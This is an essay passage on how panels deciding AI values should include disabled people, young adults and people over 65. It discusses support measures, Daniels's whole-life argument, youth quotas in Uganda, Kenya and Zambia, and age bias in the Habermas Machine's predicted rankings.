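The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities holds that all disabled people can participate fully and effectively, whatever their impairment. This is a sensible principle for removing barriers, but it overstates what some people can do. Some people with profound intellectual disabilities don't use language and couldn't debate a rule however much support they had. They still have interests that a panel can damage, and the people who know them best will have to speak for them.

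### What support has achieved

The committee lists the support that organisers owe members who need it. For people with intellectual disabilities, this includes assistants at meetings and documents in Easy Read, which uses short sentences and pictures. Others may need captions, sign language interpreters or guide interpreters for deafblind people. Organisers should also pay for travel and set realistic timetables, since many of the organisations rely on volunteers. The pace of the UN's scientific panel, where most members attended two or three meetings a week, would be unmanageable for some people whose condition causes fatigue.

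The best-known result of disabled people's participation is the convention. The committee, which is hardly a neutral judge, says they played a "decisive role" in drafting it and improved its quality. Robert Martin, who spent much of his childhood in institutions in New Zealand, became a campaigner for people with intellectual disabilities and took part in the negotiations over the convention. In 2016 the member states elected him to the committee, making him the first person with an intellectual disability to sit on a UN treaty body. He was serving on it, with support, when it adopted its general comment on participation. In 2023, after many years of work in her party, Mar Galcerán entered Valencia's regional parliament and became the first person with Down's syndrome to sit in a parliament in Spain.

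These examples show that some people with an intellectual disability can do such work. They don't show how often support succeeds, because people hear about Martin and Galcerán only because they were exceptional. It can also be hard to tell whether a supported member is expressing their own view or a supporter's. An organiser can reduce that risk by letting members choose their own supporters, paying the supporters from a separate budget, and giving members time to study the papers before a vote.

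AI might provide some of this support. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model could coach participants before a discussion by asking questions that help them put their views into words. It also warns that a model that predicts what people want may misread those who struggle to express themselves, and that one-to-one coaching risks manipulation. If the coach came from the company whose rules the panel was discussing, members would have good reason to ask for a human instead.

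### The whole-life argument

Age differs from the other traits because people normally pass through every age. A rule that gives women less say than men leaves every woman worse off for life. Suppose people had one vote a year between 20 and 40, three between 40 and 60, and two between 60 and 80. Everyone who lived to 80 would have had 120 votes. The American philosopher Norman Daniels argued in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988) that a society can treat age groups differently and still treat people equally over their lives. He compared dividing resources among age groups to one prudent person spreading resources over a lifetime. On this view, a panel with no members under 30 wrongs nobody, since its members were young once and today's young people can join later.

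The argument works only if people live long enough to take their turn. Life expectancy in Nigeria is about thirty years lower than in Japan, so many Nigerians would never reach the age at which they would have the most say.

The argument also applies to age groups but not to generations, because people leave an age group as they get older but remain in their generation. People who are 22 in 2026, for example, will always have looked for a first job while employers were trying out AI on junior work. If the rules that companies write now prove hard to change, people who are young today will live with them longest, and a panel seat at 50 may come too late.

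The strongest objection concerns how people treat one another at any given time. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie imagined a society of lords and peasants who regularly changed places. Their lives would be equal as a whole, yet at every moment some people would be bowing to others. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure develops this objection in *Justice Across Ages* (2021). She accepts that whole lives matter and that some inequalities between ages are fair, but she thinks people of different ages should also be able to meet as equals now. In her view, a society that belittles or ignores its young people wrongs them even if they will run it later.

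### Youth quotas

In an earlier article, *Better Procedures for Fairer Outcomes*, Bidadanure borrows Phillips's phrase to argue for a "politics of youth presence". She gives a substantive and a symbolic reason for youth quotas in parliaments. The substantive reason is that young members make parliament more likely to pass fair policies for young people. The symbolic reason is that seeing young people in parliament can help to create a "community of political equals" and may encourage others of their age to take part in politics.

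Her substantive reason applies to an AI panel better than her symbolic one. Few people could name a member of an AI panel, so appointing a 24-year-old to one won't inspire many others. It could still change what the panel discusses. Young adults are among the first to have studied, looked for work and sought company with chatbots available, and many of the interests this gives them are not yet clearly defined.

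Several countries use youth quotas. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, sorts them into reserved seats, legal quotas for candidates, and quotas that parties adopt voluntarily. Uganda reserves five seats in parliament for people under 30, at least one of them for a woman. Kenya has twelve seats for party nominees who represent young people, disabled people and workers. Because the three groups share these seats, a party can choose whichever group it finds most convenient. AI panel organisers who want both young and disabled members should therefore set separate minimums, though a young disabled member could count towards both.

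Quotas can also be very small. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU 2026) reports that Zambia's National Assembly adopted a 5 percent quota for candidates under 35 in December 2025, along with quotas for women and disabled people. About half of all Zambians are under 18, so people under 35 make up most of the country's adults. The IPU says the quota is too low to guarantee the IPU's own targets of 15 percent of members aged 30 or younger and 35 percent aged 40 or younger. For the European Parliament, the Jacques Delors Centre's *“This time I’ve voted”, but am I represented?* proposes legal candidate quotas to bring young people's share of seats closer to their share of the population.

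### Young adults

People aged 18 to 29 are about a quarter of the world's adults, which would give them ten seats out of forty by headcount. Their claim rests mainly on their stake in how AI behaves and on what they know. Structural disadvantage gives them only a moderate claim, since low pay and junior positions are temporary for many of them. Past exclusion gives them little, because everyone ages out of the group. Age is salient, and employers and landlords treat a 20-year-old differently from a 50-year-old, but the difference fades gradually.

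Expert panels usually lack young adults unless they reserve places for them, because they recruit people with established reputations, which few have at 25. Two or three young adults would be a reasonable minimum for an advisory panel. Paid online surveys rarely lack young adults. Adult panels of every kind exclude minors, who are nearly three in ten of the world's people.

### People over 65

People over 65 make up about one in seven of the world's adults, so a proportional panel of forty would include close to six of them. They are more common on expert panels than young adults are, because professors often work into their seventies, but a retired professor may have little in common with an 80-year-old who has never been online.

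Older people have a stronger claim than young people on grounds of structural disadvantage, because few of them can expect their position to improve. Many also become disabled, and the UN disability convention's committee says governments should consult older people and people with dementia. Past exclusion adds little to their claim, as with young adults, because older people have usually kept the vote, although some laws set upper age limits for particular posts, such as the rule that Canadian senators must retire at 75. Old age is highly salient, and strangers may speak more slowly to someone with white hair. Older people also have a lot at stake in medical advice and in how well AI systems resist being used for fraud. Those who never choose to use a chatbot are still affected if a bank or clinic replaces its telephone staff with one.

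The whole-life argument is also weaker against older people than it first appears, because no panel on AI values existed when they were younger. Someone who is 80 now had her turn in ordinary politics, and may have had more influence at 50 than a 20-year-old has today, but she is unlikely to get another chance to sit on such a panel. A 20-year-old left off this year's panel may sit on a later one.

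Online recruitment tends to miss older people. Tessler and colleagues studied the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for common ground in small groups. A language model drafts group statements from participants' written opinions, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes, then revises the winning statement after participants criticize it. The team trained it with 2,110 people from a British online research platform, who matched the British population reasonably well except that too few were over 65.

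This matters because the second model's predictions in effect serve as the participants' votes. If it learned mostly from younger people, it may predict older people's rankings less accurately. The system performed as well with a sample that matched the population as it had with the online volunteers. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because an average can hide a gap between groups. About a fifth of people in Britain are over 65. If the predictions were 10 percentage points less accurate for them than for everyone else, overall accuracy would fall by only 2 points, which a modest test could easily miss. Tessler and colleagues call for separate tests on different groups, targeted recruitment and help for people who find technology difficult.

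A quota for older people also needs narrow age bands. In British Columbia's citizens' assembly, the over-70s were badly underrepresented, but people over 55 held 34 percent of the seats and made up 31 percent of adults, so a single over-55 quota would have been met. Organisers who want to hear from the oldest people should set a separate quota for those over 75, invite them by post or telephone, and offer to visit people who can't travel, including those in care homes.
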